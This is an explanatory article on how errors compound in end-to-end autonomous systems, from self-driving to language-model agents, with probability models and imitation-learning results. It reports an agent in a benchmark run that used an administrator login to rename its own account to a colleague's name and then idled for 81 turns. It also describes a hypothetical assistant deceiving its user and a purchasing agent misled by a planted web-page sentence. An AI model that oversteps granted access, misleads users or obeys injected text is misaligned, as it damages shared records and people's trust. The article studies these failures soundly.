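# Reliability of long chains of delegated decisions in end-to-end autonomous systems

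## What is delegated when a system is trained end to end

An end-to-end autonomous system is a machine-learning system that turns input into action without hand-written intermediate stages that people have specified and checked. Some of these systems drive cars, turning camera images into steering and braking. Others do office or software work, in which a language model takes a written request and then browses, writes code and sends messages, sometimes for hours. People supply the goal, and the system makes the many smaller decisions involved in pursuing it. Researchers study how often a chain of these decisions produces the result people wanted, how the odds change as the chain grows, and what happens when the same system takes on thousands of tasks.

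End-to-end training has spread quickly. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), it is displacing modular designs as the dominant engineering and commercial strategy in self-driving. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of language-model agents, describes a similar shift in which planning, tool use and memory, once handled by program logic outside the model, are increasingly built into the model's own parameters.

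### A renamed account

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests such agents in a simulated software company with 175 tasks, working office programs (a code host, a file store and a chat service) and colleagues played by a language model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the published runs.

The agent's task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had an administrator's login to the chat, and it used the user administration page to change the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account's original name not restored.

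In Xu and colleagues' account of what is probably the same episode, the agent could not find the right person in the chat and renamed another user. The difference between the accounts matters little for reliability, because in both the agent changed a shared record that it should not have changed.

The instruction specified whom to ask, through which channel, and what the result should be. The agent had to decide how to find Alex in the directory, what to do if it could not find Alex there, what the administrator's login was for, how to tell whether a message had reached the right person, and how long to wait. No person saw these choices before they took effect. The brief was not unusually careless, since Xu and colleagues aimed for tasks clear enough that a human worker could finish them without asking for clarification. Of the agent's 98 actions, Wang and colleagues count only two that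 changed anything outside the agent, the new name and the misdirected message. The damage came from how the steps connected, and they remark that no single step looks like a familiar model error.

### Terms

An *agent* is a model that acts repeatedly through tools or controls and receives the results. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and determines when to stop. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, including all the agent's inputs and actions. A *sub-decision* is a choice the system makes in pursuit of a goal that no person individually specified or approved. Renaming the account and each further turn of waiting were sub-decisions.

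*Designer's intent* means what the people who built or instructed the system wanted, including what they did not write down. *Unintended behaviour* is behaviour that departs from that intent. The unwritten part matters a great deal, as notation from Wang and colleagues helps show. They write a task specification as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*), where *G* is an outcome that must hold at the end, *I* is the set of invariants the run must preserve, *A* is the set of authorised actions, and *B* is a budget. Completing the task requires only that *G* holds in the final state, while completing it within policy also requires that every action belongs to *A* and that the invariants hold wherever they apply.

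An agent can satisfy *G* with actions outside *A*. If the puzzled colleague had replied with the address, the agent could have copied the repository, started the server and satisfied *G*, even though it had falsified the user directory. Xu and colleagues describe one software task whose scored checkpoints are a cloned repository, a built program and a running server. None of these checkpoints covers the user directory. For the renamed-account task, Wang and colleagues exclude writes to the directory from *A*, which is surely what the benchmark's makers wanted. But they reconstructed *A* after the fact, and for most everyday jobs nobody writes it out in full.

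Wang and colleagues also borrow three terms from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with systems that must keep working when parts of them go wrong. A *fault* is a candidate cause of an error. An *error* is a deviation in the state of the system or its surroundings. A *failure* is a violation of the specification. In the run, the fault was the agent's choice to rename an account when it could have searched the directory. The errors were the wrong name in the directory and the agent's working assumption that Alex had received the question. The failure was that the run ended with no repository and no server.

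Distinguishing these matters because an error does not always become a failure. *Recovery* means returning to a correct state before that happens. It was possible here because two observations in the log contained evidence against the agent's assumption, but nothing in the run acted on them. Recovery also has limits, since resetting the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have restored the account's old name.

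*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegating a task from merely splitting it up, because delegation also transfers authority and responsibility. To go well, delegation needs clear boundaries and clear intent. The features the paper uses to describe a delegated task include how coarse the request is, how much freedom it leaves over sub-tasks, and whether the task's effects are reversible, as they are when an email is drafted but not when it is sent. The renamed-account run combined a coarse request with an administrator's powers and no stated boundary on their use.

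Tomašev and colleagues also worry about long chains of agents, in which a small mismatch of intent travels down the chain because each agent passes the request on without questioning it. Separate agents at least exchange messages that somebody could inspect, whereas a single learned model may contain no such messages, depending on its architecture.

### Modular and end-to-end design

A modular driving system splits the job into stages. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning picks a path, and control moves the wheel and pedals. People define the interfaces between these stages. A typical perception module outputs a box around each object and a label such as "pedestrian", and engineers can compare these with what was on the road. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the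 main attraction of modular systems is that each module has a clear technical objective and its failures are relatively easy to interpret.

In a modular system, an error in one module can spread to later ones. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, which leads to a wrong path and possibly to a collision. An engineer can afterwards trace the error back through the interfaces to the module where it began.

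The oldest end-to-end driving system in Kapse's review is ALVINN, a three-layer neural network from 1989. Its inputs were a 30 by 32 camera image, an 8 by 32 laser range image and one feedback signal about the brightness of the road. It had 29 hidden units, and its 46 output units mainly gave the sharpness of the turn. Nobody wrote a rule for what the edge of a road looks like, and ALVINN had no intermediate output labelled "road edge" that anyone could compare with the real edge.

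Removing the interfaces between modules also removes some of the ways to check a system. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, distinguishes verification from testing. Verification reasons about a model of the system and can establish statements about all of its behaviour, such as that every state it can reach is safe. Testing can only refute such a statement, by finding a counterexample. Sifakis holds that only black-box testing, in which engineers supply inputs and look at outputs, is practical for neural networks at present, so end-to-end systems come without guarantees of trustworthiness. Kenton, Krakovna and colleagues (2024), in the safety chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, add that a learned control structure is hard to assess for completeness, and that its lack of modules makes the causes of errors hard to identify.

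Sifakis also considers traditional model-based engineering inadequate for the complexity of autonomous agents, which need neural networks for perception in any case. A modular car therefore already contains parts that nobody can verify, and the modular design makes only the interfaces between modules checkable.

The interfaces between modules also have drawbacks. A box and a label leave out most of the scene, including context that the planner might have used. A perception module trained to score well on detection may improve in ways that don't improve driving. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) summarises these problems as error propagation and limited global optimisation. When the whole system is trained on one objective, training can use planning errors to correct the perception that led to them, and the network can keep whatever information proves useful.

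That argument from mechanism is plausible, but it does not establish how large the gain is. Guan and colleagues warn that scores from different driving benchmarks support different claims and should not be combined in one ranking. Joint training also allows shortcuts. A network may rely on the car's own motion and make little use of its cameras, yet still score well on tests that only compare its output with a recorded human drive.

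Many recent systems fall between these designs. They train detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning together to improve the final plan, but keep some of the intermediate outputs visible. Guan and colleagues count these systems as end-to-end because the planning objective influences how every part is trained. They say the main design question is where to keep stable interfaces for safety and debugging. For instance, if a system outputs a planned path, ordinary software can test it for collisions before the car follows it, which is much harder to do with only a steering command. How end-to-end a system is therefore depends on which sub-decisions somebody can still check.

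Language-model agents are hard to place on this scale. The renamed-account run left a fully readable log of 201 events, but no stage between the request and the action had a specified output, so there was nothing to check the action against.

### Chance mistakes and consistent ones

Some sub-decisions go wrong by chance, on steps the model usually gets right, and a second attempt would probably go better. Others go wrong consistently because they serve something other than what the designers wanted.

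Kenton and colleagues draw a closely related distinction between capability failures, where the system lacks a skill, and goal-related failures, where it has the skill but pursues the wrong goal. In one of their hypothetical examples, an assistant learns to schedule meetings for a user who likes to meet in restaurants. During a pandemic the user would rather not, but the assistant keeps booking restaurants and misleads the user about a vaccine to secure a restaurant meeting. It carries out each step competently in pursuit of the wrong goal. Ten copies of this assistant taking a vote would also choose the restaurant, so repetition and voting, which help with chance mistakes, do little here.

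A system can fail consistently without pursuing a rival goal. Xu and colleagues found that one agent got stuck on many of their tasks because it could not click the button that closed a welcome window. This failure was consistent, but it came from a lack of skill.

The renamed account is harder to classify. Xu and colleagues discuss it under the heading of self-deception, as a fake shortcut that skips the hard part of a task, which suggests something more regular than a slip. One log is not enough to tell which it was. A slip would be the better guess if the same agent renamed an account only once in fifty attempts, but forty times would be a pattern to explain.

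### The 2016 argument and a reply

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes a much-cited early case for expecting more of this trouble. It defines an accident as a situation in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, the right objective may take too many resources to evaluate often, or the system may have learned badly from too little or poorly chosen data.

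Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problem of complex environments with a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because the reward depends only on the box. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a real room holds too many things the robot could damage for anyone to list. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so a system that optimises it may cause a great deal of disruption for a tiny advantage. The larger the environment, the more the objective leaves out. Amodei and colleagues also expect such side effects to be bad on average, since the existing state of things tends to reflect what people want. In the renamed-account run, the user directory was likewise something the objective left out and the system damaged.

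Autonomy can also lead to more accidents. When a system only makes recommendations, a person can catch its mistakes before they take effect, whereas a system in direct control can do harm that people are in no position to correct. Autonomy does not in itself make wrong choices more frequent, but people intercept fewer of them, so more end as accidents. Amodei and colleagues name a further trend, towards reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which ties a system's behaviour more closely to its surroundings. They call all of these possible amplifiers of accident risk. They concede that case-by-case fixes had handled many safety problems until then, but argue that the trend towards "end-to-end, fully autonomous systems" calls for a unified approach.

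The argument is careful, but it relies on a fictional cleaning robot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the original paper's five research problems with real cases. Two were fatal crashes, of an Uber test car and a Tesla, in which investigators' findings largely concerned how people and companies had supervised the automation. Another was a lawsuit over private viewing records that Netflix had exposed in a contest to improve its recommendations. The harm to subscribers in that case came from a company's choice about data, not from an agent's actions.

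The last case was IBM's Watson, which a Houston cancer centre tried to turn into a treatment adviser at a cost of $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system worked from guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe say that it then could not adapt when a new drug, approved on results from 55 patients, changed the treatment of lung cancer. (The example is shakier than it looks: they date the drug's breakthrough to 2018, and the article they cite for the project's end is from 2017.)

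They conclude from these cases that failures seldom originate in the technical artefact itself. They ask researchers to look at errors in engineering practice, to test their categories against real incidents, and to consider people other than the designers, since a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt somebody. The four cases were picked because they fit the categories under review, so they cannot show how common each kind of failure is. The cases also don't count against the 2016 point about autonomy, because in both crashes a human was supposed to be supervising and was not doing it effectively. But the criticism of engineering practice does apply to the renamed account. The agent could change the directory only because its set-up included an administrator's login, and providing that login was not one of the agent's sub-decisions.

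### The claims at issue

Behind these arguments stand three claims that evidence can test.

1. **Errors accumulate over steps.** If a task needs *N* steps, each right with probability *p* and independently of the others, all of them come out right with probability *p*^*N*, which shrinks quickly as *N* grows. Real agents can recover, and a mistake can also make the next one more likely, so the true curve may lie above or below this one.
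2. **Autonomy in a complex environment loosens the tie between intent and behaviour.** This goes beyond saying that agents slip. It predicts that longer and less supervised work brings more departures from what people wanted, including competent pursuit of something else. It would be wrong if those departures turned out to be no more common there than in short, supervised tasks.
3. **Good average performance does not give reliability over many tasks.** A system with a 90% success rate may always fail on the same tenth of its tasks, or it may fail on any task now and then. In the first case a user can learn which jobs to keep back. In the second, every job needs checking.

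## Mathematical models of how errors add up

The simplest model assumes that a task has *n* independent steps, that each step succeeds with probability *p*, and that a single wrong step makes the whole task fail. The task then succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. With 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the task succeeds only about 36% of the time.

The same equation gives the length at which success falls to a chosen level *s*. Setting *p*^*n* = *s* and taking logarithms gives *n* ln *p* = ln *s*, so the length is

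*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call *H* the horizon length. It counts steps, unlike the time horizon, which measures a task by how long a skilled person would need for it. Rounded to whole steps, the formula gives:

| Per-step success rate | Length at 50% success | Length at 90% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
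| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

When *p* is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles it.

People draw opposite lessons from this arithmetic. The gloomy one is that an agent can get 99 steps in 100 right and still fail more than half of its 70-step tasks. A user who wants 99% reliability from that agent can give it one step at a time. Sinha and colleagues stress the hopeful one. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a negligible gain on a test of single steps, yet it makes the feasible task ten times longer. For the 50% length to double from 64 steps to 128, *p* has to rise by about 0.54 percentage points, and the next doubling takes only 0.27. Scores on short tests can therefore flatten while the length of feasible tasks keeps growing exponentially. (A smaller gain in percentage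 points is not necessarily an easier one, since each doubling still means removing half of the remaining errors.)

### LeCun's argument against language models

An autoregressive language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and for many years at Meta, has used the *p*^*n* model since 2023 to argue that this design is fundamentally flawed. The *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (May 2023) records his claims that the process diverges exponentially from the correct answer and that this cannot be fixed within the current architecture.

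LeCun (2024) argues in the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* that if each token has probability *e* of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. He concludes that autoregressive models "are doomed" and need a major redesign. He was still saying so in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

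Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists the argument's assumptions: *e* is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The meaning of *e* depends on which answers belong in the "set of correct answers". Suppose a model writes a wrong sum, corrects it two lines later and ends with the right total. If that answer counts as correct, a wrong token need not take the answer out of the set, and *e* is far smaller than the rate at which the model writes wrong tokens. If it doesn't count, *e* is easier to measure, but the formula understates how often the final answer is right. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs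 are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that errors don't only accumulate, because a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer and then revise it.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) formalizes the argument about snowballing errors by assuming that each prompt has exactly one correct response, so any departure from it is an error. The paper also points out that, by the chain rule of probability, a sufficiently expressive next-token predictor can represent any distribution over sequences. On this account, snowballing errors show only how a model can fail to execute a plan during generation.

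Even if all three assumptions hold, the "doomed" claim depends on the size of *e*. Any fixed *e* above zero guarantees failure at some length, but a smaller *e* makes that length greater. A 10,000-token answer has an even chance of being correct if *e* is about 0.00007. Training can lower *e*, and the slides give no lower limit for it. The formula (1 − *e*)^*n* is not specific to language, so it could also apply to LeCun's proposed alternative, a system that plans by applying a learned model of the world one time step after another, because errors could enter at those steps too.

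### Steps that matter less than others

Many tokens in a long answer could change without making it wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build this into the model. They divide the *n* tokens into *k* key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and a remainder that grammar and the preceding text largely determine. With error rates *e*₁ for key tokens and *e*₂ for the others, the answer is correct with probability of about

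(1 − *e*₁)^*k* × (1 − *e*₂)^(*n* − *k*).

If *e*₂ shrinks towards zero as context builds up, only *k* matters. If *k* grows with the logarithm of *n*, the probability of success falls as a power of *n*, which is much slower than exponential decay. The probability stops falling once *k* stops growing.

Arbuzov and colleagues' main evidence is other researchers' measurement that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend appreciably on distant context. This supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. If key tokens are a steady 9% of any text, their number, *k*, grows in proportion to the text's length, *n*, and the decay is still exponential. Having few key tokens does not by itself improve the success rate either. A text of 1,000 tokens with an average error rate of 0.1% is fully correct about 37% of the time. If all those errors fall on 90 key tokens, each of these has an error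 rate of about 1.1%, and the text is still fully correct about 37% of the time. The decay is slower than exponential only if *k* grows more slowly than *n*. Arbuzov and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

The hypothesis will probably hold for some agent jobs and not for others. In the renamed-account run, hardly any action had an effect outside the agent. But an agent that pays 500 invoices makes 500 consequential choices, even if only a few tokens matter in each.

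A task may also tolerate some errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as acceptable when its distance from a reference output is within a set tolerance. For code, the distance can be the number of failed tests. If a chain has 100 independent steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the chance of no errors is 37%, but the chance of at most two is 92%. Allowing two errors barely helps at 1,000 steps, where the expected number is ten. Allowing errors in 2% of the steps works much better at that length, and the chance of success then rises as the chain grows, because the tolerance is above the 1% error rate.

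### Errors that are not independent

The *union bound* needs no assumption about how errors relate to each other. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of *n* steps fails with probability *e*, the task therefore fails with probability at most *n* × *e*.

If a task needs all 50 of its steps to succeed, and each step succeeds 99% of the time, the task's success rate can be anywhere from 50% to 99%, depending on how errors are distributed across runs. The lower limit comes from the union bound and is reached when no run contains more than one error. The upper limit is the reliability of a single step and is reached when all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs. If errors are independent, the success rate is 60.5%. For tasks with 100 or more steps, the lower limit is zero.

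Dependence between errors can push the chance of an error-free run well above *p*^*n* or well below it, as Wang and colleagues note. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) treats *p*^*n* as an upper bound in practice because real errors are correlated and can cascade, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs at 2% of steps on the other half, for an average error rate of 1%. After 100 steps, 57% of runs are free of error, compared with the 37% that *p*^*n* gives for *p* = 0.99. The share is higher because the errors are concentrated in the harder tasks, where many of them fall in runs that already contain an error.

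Cascades lower success only when the agent could otherwise have recovered from the first mistake. If one mistake ruins the task, later mistakes don't change the outcome. Alenezi's conclusion would be right in another common case, where *p* comes from measurements on short, fresh tasks and the later steps of a long task are harder.

### Risk that changes during a run

To let the risk vary, replace the single *p* with a *hazard rate*, the probability of failing at the next step given no failure so far. If the hazard at step *t* is *h*ₜ, a run gets through *n* steps without failing with probability

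(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ).

This product is exact even if the steps depend on each other, because each factor is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If the hazard is constant, the product is *p*^*n*. A rising hazard makes long tasks less reliable than an extrapolation from short ones would suggest, and a falling hazard makes them more reliable.

For the agent with well-suited and badly suited tasks, the average hazard falls from 1% at the first step to about 0.23% at step 101. The risk within each run stays at zero or 2%, but the riskier runs drop out, so by step 101 most of the surviving runs are on tasks that suit the agent. A falling curve in pooled data is therefore weak evidence that agents become more reliable as a run continues. Wang and colleagues define one hazard averaged over all runs that survive to a step and another for a run with a particular history.

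*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models an error rate that rises with each step. The error probability at a step is a baseline *q* plus *c* times the expected number of earlier errors, which remain in the model's input. At step *t*, this probability is about *q*(1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1). With *q* = 1% and *c* = 0.05, it reaches 11% at step 50. The approximation breaks down before step 100, where it gives a probability above one. The paper presents the model as an intuition and does not fit *q* or *c* to data. It adds that when some steps are harder than others, a positive *c* does not guarantee that the error probability rises.

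This growth requires the run to continue after a mistake, so the equation describes mistakes per step, not the hazard of final failure. In imitation learning, where a network copies an expert's recorded actions, a related result shows that the worst-case loss from small errors grows with the square of the number of steps.

### Checks and recovery

If a step errs with probability *e* and a check catches and corrects a share *v* of the errors, the probability that the step's final result is wrong is *e*(1 − *v*). A check with *v* = 0.9 on each step raises the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9%. This increases the 50% length, the number of steps at which the whole chain has a 50% chance of being correct, from 69 to 693.

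Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, models agents that pass work along a chain. Three agents that are each right 85% of the time give a correct final result about 61% of the time. A check between agents that corrects half of the errors would raise that to 79%. In Mittal's simulation of five-agent chains, agents that can advertise skills without proof end up about 55% reliable each, and the chain succeeds about 5% of the time. Under Mittal's proposed scheme of screening, reputation and checks, the chain succeeds more than 80% of the time. Most of that gain comes from better agents. Five unchecked agents at the simulation's higher reliability of 92% would succeed 66% of the time, and checks that catch half of the errors would raise this to about 82%. The simulation uses no language models, and Mittal chose all the reliabilities in advance.

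These calculations assume that a check's misses are unrelated to the mistakes it looks for. Models with similar training tend to fail on the same inputs, so Mittal offers the calculation as a planning tool, not a guarantee. Wang and colleagues give the general rule that the chance of two checks both missing an error is the first check's miss rate times the second's miss rate *on the errors the first one missed*. Two checks that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if they were independent. If the second misses 80% of the errors that got past the first, they together miss 16%, and the second check adds little.

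An agent may also find its own mistake some steps later. Miranda proposes a model in which the agent is either on track or off track and can move between the two states at each step. With a 1% chance per step of going off track and a 10% chance of returning, the probability of being on track settles near 91%, however long the task. Miranda suggests testing this model against (1 − *e*)^*n* on systems that use a hard checker, such as the proof-checking program Lean, but reports no result.

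Some errors, however, become permanent before anyone repairs them. Wang and colleagues add a third state for this. A run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step:

- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*;
- a contaminated run returns to clean with probability *r*, fails for good with probability *b*, and otherwise stays contaminated;
- a failed run stays failed.

With illustrative values of *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05 and no recovery (*r* = 0), about 11% of runs have avoided failure after 100 steps, and more than half of these are contaminated by an error. With *r* = 0.25, survival rises to about 64%, and about 58% of all runs are clean.

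A contaminated run eventually either recovers, at rate *r*, or fails, at rate *b*, so it fails with probability *b*/(*b* + *r*). If *r* = 0, failure is certain. If *r* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.05, the probability of failure is 0.05/0.30, or one in six. The agent makes mistakes as often as before, but the run recovers from five out of six of them.

Recovery slows the decay, but as long as *b* is above zero, some contaminated runs fail before they recover, and survival still falls exponentially over a long enough task. At *r* = 0.25, the hazard settles at about 0.46% per step, which halves the surviving runs every 150 steps and leaves about 1% of them after 1,000. The decay is absent from Miranda's model only because that model has no permanent failure.

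The hazard in the three-state model also rises at first, even though *q*, *b* and *r* never change. A clean run has to become contaminated before it can fail, so the hazard is zero at the first step, climbs for about ten steps and then levels off. An observer who saw only the failures might conclude that the agent was getting worse.

The model's least realistic feature may be its constant *r*. In the renamed-account run, the agent reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. With *r* = 0.25, the chance of missing an error for 81 turns in a row is less than one in a billion. An agent is presumably less likely to notice a mistake it has overlooked for eighty turns than one it has just made, and a constant *r* leaves this out.

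### Intent along a chain of delegates

The same arithmetic applies to instructions that pass from one delegate to another. The economist Oliver Williamson used it in 1967 to explain why firms do not grow without limit. If each layer of managers carries out only a fraction of what the layer above intended, the share of the original intent that gets carried out shrinks geometrically with the number of layers, an effect Williamson called control loss.

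Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the idea to chains of AI agents. If each hand-over preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − *e*, the loss after *k* hand-overs is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*. With *e* = 0.03, the loss is 14.1% for five agents and 26.3% for ten. They interpret these figures as the share of the intent that is lost. Strictly, because *e* is a probability, the figures are the share of chains in which the intent is lost at some point. A user would experience the two differently, because with ten agents the first would make every result slightly wrong, while the second would make about three results in ten wrong and leave the rest right.

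Economists usually attribute such losses to the delegate's own interests, such as a manager's preference for an easy life. Darapaneni and colleagues assume that an artificial agent has no such interests and find three other sources of loss: nobody can write the objective out completely, the agent acts on information the principal never sees, and the principal sees results but not the reasoning behind them. In their hypothetical example, a purchasing agent reads a planted sentence on a vendor's web page, treats a rival vendor as unavailable, and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review.

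Errors compound in this way only if each delegate works from the previous delegate's version of the instruction. Organisations of people often have little choice but to work like this, but software can easily attach the original request to every message. Each agent then interprets the original request itself, so a misreading by the third agent does not have to reach the fourth. If only the last agent's reading affected the result, the loss would be *e* for a chain of any length.

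In practice the fourth agent also receives the third agent's work, and rereading the original request will not correct a wrong figure in a spreadsheet unless the agent also checks the figure. The request may also omit something its author intended, and if it is ambiguous, ten agents may all misread it in the same way. Still, alternative routes for information seem to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with 29,000 executions in which other researchers corrupted the messages between agents. Teams with a flat layout kept a 53% success rate, while sequential and hierarchical teams kept about 3%.

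### Putting numbers into the models

Hardly any of these parameters come from measurements. Wang and colleagues chose *q*, *b* and *r* to illustrate a mechanism, and Darapaneni and colleagues present their chain as a conceptual model with declared parameters. The equations can still rule out some inferences, such as that correlated errors must lower success, and they show which quantities deserve measuring. In the three-state model, the recovery rate is as important to measure as the error rate, but benchmarks that report only final success reveal neither.

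Even the number of steps, *n*, is hard to define. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual run, since repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations. When success is plotted against the number of actions taken, long runs fail more often partly because earlier failures lengthened them. Measuring tasks by the time a skilled person needs avoids this problem, but an hour of human work does not correspond to a fixed number of steps.

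Different mechanisms can also produce the same curve. Researchers have fitted both constant and falling hazards to benchmark results. A falling hazard could arise because an agent's risk of failure declines during a run or because the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Repeating each task many times helps separate these explanations. If an agent nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others of the same length, differences between tasks account for much of the curve.

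Finally, the value of *p*, the probability that a step is right, depends on what counts as "right". For example, the hypothetical assistant that keeps booking restaurants during a pandemic would score close to 100% on every step if the grader checked whether each message was well written and each booking went through, and *p*^*n* would then predict success. Judged by what the user wanted, however, the run went wrong when the assistant chose a restaurant, and each competent step after that made the unwanted meeting more likely.

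## Theorems and experiments on learned driving and robot control

The simplest way to train an end-to-end car is to record a person driving and fit a network that maps each camera image to the steering angle the person chose. This is *behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly every recorded image shows the road from there. If the trained network steers slightly too far to the right, the next image shows the road from a position the driver rarely occupied. The network has few training examples from that position, so it is more likely to make another error. The car then drifts further, and the images become even less like the training data. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the model's own actions lead it into is called *covariate shift*.

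Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, had already noticed the problem. He points out in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a network learning from a driver who keeps to the centre never encounters a situation in which it must recover. The three-state model treated recovery as a given rate, *r*, but a cloned driver has to learn to recover, and good demonstrations contain no examples of it.

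### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on how much the drift can worsen performance. Suppose the learner picks a different action from the expert with average probability *e* per step, measured in the situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the learner's expected total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most *eT*².

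Until its first mistake, the learner is where the expert would have been, so *e* describes its risk. After that mistake, *e* no longer limits the risk, and in the worst case every remaining step adds a loss of 1. If the risk is the same at every step, a first mistake at step *t* has a probability of at most *e* and affects at most *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Summing over all steps gives about *eT*²/2. If the risk is concentrated at the start, where a mistake can affect the whole run, the sum can approach *eT*².

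With *e* = 0.0001 and *T* = 1,000, a learner would average 0.1 bad steps per run if it recovered immediately from every mistake, and about 50 if it never recovered. The chance of at least one mistake in a run is about 10% in both cases, so the quadratic growth comes from the damage that follows a mistake. If a single mistake ruins the task, the probability of success is *p*^*n*, regardless of covariate shift.

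The bound is also tight, because some problems do produce quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes follows if one mistake makes every later prediction wrong until another mistake happens to correct the sequence. With an error rate of 0.1% on correct inputs, the formula gives about 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps, compared with one if errors were independent.

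### DAgger

Ross and Bagnell proposed two remedies in which the learner gradually takes over from the expert during training. One of them trains a separate policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) for every time step, which is impractical for long tasks. The other produces a random mixture of policies, some of them worse than others. Ross and colleagues then introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which produces a single policy:

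1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task itself. In some versions the expert still controls a share of the steps, which shrinks from round to round.
3. The expert labels every situation that came up with the action they would have taken there.
4. These labelled situations join all the earlier data, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
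5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

If the second policy drifts towards the kerb, the third trains on views from near the kerb, each with the expert's correction attached.

The new bound comes from starting with a run that the expert controls throughout and handing it over to the learner one step at a time. A hand-over adds cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, which happens with probability *e*, now measured in the situations the *learner* encounters. If one wrong action adds at most *u* to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the *T* hand-overs add at most *uTe*.

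The extra cost depends on *u*. If the expert could return the car to the middle of the lane within a few steps of a wrong action, *u* is a small constant and the extra cost is of order *eT*. If the wrong action sends the car off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is again of order *eT*². DAgger can teach a system to recover only from mistakes that an expert could recover from.

The two bounds also use different values of *e*. A simple network might copy an expert well in the middle of the road but poorly across the much wider range of positions that DAgger collects. Its *e* would then be higher under DAgger, offsetting part of the gain.

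Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The learner updated the steering five times a second, using a linear function of the pixels in an image shrunk to 25 by 19. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. With plain imitation, more laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were all much alike. With the mixture method from the earlier paper, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

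The game made the test easier by putting the kart back in the centre of the track after each fall, so no mistake was permanent. The kart also moved at a fixed speed on a single track.

A second test used the platform game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The program could read the game's internal state and always jumped well before an obstacle, so the plain imitator had no example of what to do when pressed up against one and often got stuck. DAgger's policies ran into obstacles during training, and the expert labeled the correct actions, from which they learned to get free. The best DAgger policy covered about 3,030 of roughly 4,250 units per stage.

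The gain was much smaller in a third test, on reading handwritten words one letter at a time. Accuracy rose from 83.6% with ordinary training to 85.5% with DAgger. Here the model's earlier output made up only a small part of its next input, which otherwise came from the image of the next letter. A misread letter does not change the rest of the page, whereas a steering error changes everything the camera sees next. How much covariate shift matters in a task depends on this feedback. (Language models are an intermediate case, since their own earlier text stays in their input.)

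### Synthetic mistakes

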